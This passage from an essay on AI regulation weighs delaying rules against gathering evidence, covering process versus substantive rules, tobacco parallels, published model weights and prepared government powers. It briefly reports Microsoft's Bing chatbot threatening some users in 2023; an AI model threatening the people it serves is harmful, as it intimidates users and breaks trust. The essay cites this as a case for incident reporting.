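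Kapoor and Narayanan believe that rival states can match the most advanced models within months. If so, even a short halt could end the American lead, but a lead that brief also justifies fewer sacrifices in safety. Rivalry may also make regulation worse in the competing countries. Shen argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension* that governments competing over AI define national security so loosely that they cut themselves off from one another and learn less from each other's rules.

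### Who holds the evidence

The main academic case against waiting is that the missing evidence may never arrive on its own. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). Other researchers therefore missed a chance to learn from an early failure that had done little harm.

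Casper and colleagues describe several other biases. Researchers can easily test whether a model insults a particular group, but subtler prejudice and effects on a whole society are harder to measure. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger*'s nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986 made it easier for engineers to neglect warnings.

Another concern is that industry money may influence AI research. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott 2025) cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88 per cent of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken funding from them. The figure indicates how close the relationship is but doesn't measure how much it changes results. Some of the best-known people warning about AI, such as Geoffrey Hinton, have also worked for these companies.

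### Process rules and substantive rules

Casper and colleagues conclude that ignorance is a reason to pass rules that produce information. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what companies may make or do, from process regulation, which governs how they work and what they must record. Hiscott's comparison is with food, where a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is a process rule. For AI, the difference might look like this:

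| Subject | Process rule | Substantive rule |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Register the model and report its safety tests | Do not release a model that fails a set test |
| Security | Document how the company protects its models | Meet a fixed security standard |
| Incidents | Report a serious incident within a set time | Withdraw the model after a serious incident |

Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason not to postpone process rules. With a badly chosen threshold, a substantive rule might ban a useful model, while a registration rule would only cause some unnecessary paperwork.

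"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists fifteen measures that would produce evidence about AI risks, including outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and reports on how people use models after release. By its count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of them and partly adopted five more. Britain and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI.

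The academics on both sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also supported transparency requirements and thought a registry of capable models might help, although they wanted more research first on which models to cover and what companies should disclose. Narayanan and Kapoor support whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports. The larger disagreement is with people who expect even these duties to lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded lawmakers. That is mostly right, but lawmakers can also overreact to a single alarming report.

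Process rules can be expensive or useless if governments design them badly. Dickinson and Frazier point to environmental impact statements, which US agencies must write before approving large projects and which may cost $250,000 to $2 million each. Even $2 million would be only 2 per cent of the cost of a $100 million training run, so the expense would matter little to a frontier developer, but the delay would matter more. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found in 2020 that the average statement took about four and a half years. Requiring an AI company to finish a review like that before release would in effect be a ban. A duty to report while the model is in use avoids this problem, though it can't stop a dangerous release.

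Dickinson and Frazier also warn that disclosure without experts to read it gives only the appearance of oversight. Companies have a reason to make the documents uninformative, too. Lawyers often advise staff not to write down dangers, because opponents can use the record in court. Casper and colleagues would therefore require companies to keep records, publish redacted versions and let courts compare a company's practices with its competitors'. A company could still fill its reports with bland language, so the effectiveness of these rules would depend heavily on whether outside assessors could examine the model themselves.

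### The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess the origin of three quotations that call for more evidence before acting. One comes from a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from members of Congress opposing SB 1047 in 2024, and one from Fred Singer arguing against climate action in 1990. The quotations are strikingly similar, but honest doubters use the same words, and they are sometimes right. In Mazur's sample of 31 health warnings, 13 turned out to be wrong.

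The evidence of harm was also stronger for tobacco. By 1965, large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General had said publicly that smoking caused it. Nobody had comparable evidence of AI catastrophes in 2024. Tobacco companies denied dangers that their own scientists recognised, whereas Hiscott notes that some AI company leaders publicise the risks themselves. She adds that they may do so partly to make regulators depend on them for advice.

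The comparison is stronger on control of the evidence, because AI companies often see misuse first and decide how much to disclose. DuPont is a closer parallel here than the tobacco companies, because it funded serious research while resisting regulation.

Casper and colleagues also criticise Bommasani's group for failing to disclose that five of its seventeen members had ties to companies, including one who was a vice president at Meta. The group later added a note that some members had unlisted affiliations, but didn't name the members or the affiliations. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't refute the group's argument, and the group's call for transparency would have put new duties on some of the same companies.

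A better test of sincerity is how people respond to new evidence. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos and other models proved able to find and exploit software flaws quickly and cheaply, and some Trump administration officials wanted stricter regulation. Juan Londono of Cato argued in the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) that officials should not abandon light-touch regulation merely because the technology had improved. He supported voluntary testing before launch as an "early alert system", but he didn't say what test result should lead to a binding rule, which leaves the purpose of the alert unclear.

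### Can governments add rules later?

The claim that governments can act later is mostly true for reporting duties, doubtful for strict limits on development, and false for models that companies have already published.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* uses commercial spaceflight to argue that waiting can work. In 2004 Congress barred most federal rules on passenger safety in private spacecraft so that regulators could first learn from real flights. Operators had to tell passengers the risks and get their consent. The center credits this policy with helping to build a thriving industry.

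Commercial spaceflight is a weaker example for waiting to regulate AI than it seems. The ban on passenger rules was due to end in 2012, but Congress kept extending it, most recently to 2028. Many of the industry's successes, such as reusable rockets and lunar landers, mainly carry satellites and cargo, so the ban explains little of its growth. The government also kept its power to protect people on the ground, and most people an AI system could harm are more like them than like passengers, because they haven't agreed to the risk.

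AI models are hardest to control once their weights are published. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked online about a week after the company offered them to selected researchers, and Meta could not get the copies back. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, removing cyberattack material from the training data lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the previous version.

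A later law can still cover the next release and regulate companies that run published models for customers. Older models also become less dangerous as defenders get better tools. But no law can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and American law can't stop a Chinese company from publishing another.

The pace of progress makes detailed statutes harder to write. In 2025 the research group METR estimated that the length of software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In California, 23 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024 and the date the weaker SB 53 took effect in January 2026. If METR's trend held, AI could handle tasks about ten times as long by the end of that period. The EU took 52 months from proposing its AI Act to applying its duties on general-purpose models, long enough for a more than 150-fold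 increase.

Governments can move faster without legislation. President Trump set up voluntary reviews of new models about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. In October 2026, the White House and several leading companies agreed to a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls it in many ways a positive step. But a company can leave a voluntary agreement. A law that lets an agency update binding rules would take longer to pass but would be quicker to adapt afterwards.

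A rule that sharply reduced AI sales would now hurt ordinary savers as well as founders. In February 2026, Bloomberg put planned investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta that year at about $650 billion, much of it for data centres and chips. Anthropic went public in November and was valued at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

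Investment in data centres is a much bigger obstacle to some rules than to others. Data centres can run a well-tested model as easily as a badly tested one, so requiring safety tests and incident reports would leave most of the investment intact, but a ban on large training runs would not. Industry concentration can even make enforcement easier, because officials have fewer companies to inspect.

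Governments can regulate an industry after it has become powerful, as they did with American railways. Ali recalls in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* that states and Congress controlled railway prices when railways carried 90 per cent of America's coal. But Congress, which created a federal railway regulator in 1887, didn't clearly give it the power to set maximum rates until 1906.

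More than a billion people use AI, and many would resist losing it. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, argue that there is no practical way to undo this adoption, and that strict regulation now would mostly stop good uses, such as scientific research, without eliminating malicious ones. Their argument is persuasive against restrictions on ordinary users but applies much less to duties on developers, because few users would notice if a company had to test its next model more carefully. Users' habits could still make a popular model hard to withdraw, particularly if hospitals or schools depended on it.

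Political spending may be a greater obstacle than any of these except published weights, because it can affect every kind of rule. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI regulation, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But the industry is divided, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Companies have also not yet persuaded Congress to block state AI laws. Spending probably works better for stopping bills than for passing them, though, and stopping them is enough to prolong a permissive deferral.

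### Preparing powers in advance

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments prepare now to regulate AI but avoid strict limits until they are clearly needed. They think AI as important as the Industrial Revolution could arrive within about ten years, and that an agency needs time to hire experts and learn to do its job. Governments would require reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, build the capacity to test models and let officials update legal definitions. In the worked example's terms, these measures would raise q, the chance of withdrawing a bad technology. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible and most of the cost to fall on taxpayers.

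The proposal fits the evidence better than a detailed code or continued inaction, but it has several weaknesses. Companies could keep building more powerful models until officials decided to use the new powers, whereas an adaptive speed limit would apply from the start. Officials may hesitate, especially if the evidence is disputed and the stock market is likely to fall. The burden also might not stay negligible, because Winter and Bullock include mandatory government testing among the options, and a slow test could delay a release.

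Governments can also abuse powers they acquire in advance. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that federal power to punish AI companies already has few clear limits and could threaten free expression. Kapoor and Narayanan are concerned that the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. Short time limits, written findings and court review would reduce the danger but would also make the powers slower to use.

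Dickinson and Frazier suggest a "sunrise clause", which delays a law until the agency responsible can enforce it. This would prevent empty paperwork, but opponents could keep the law from ever taking effect by denying the agency money. A final start date would remove that incentive, but the law might then take effect before the agency is ready.

Combining prepared powers with the blueprint from Bommasani and colleagues would reduce some of the hesitation. Legislators could decide in advance that a certain test result, such as a model helping a novice to make a dangerous virus, would trigger a specific restriction. People who expect that result soon and people who think it will never happen could both accept the rule, since the sceptics would expect the restriction never to take effect. Both groups would still have to agree on a test that companies couldn't easily game, and the restriction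 would need to take effect without another vote in Congress.
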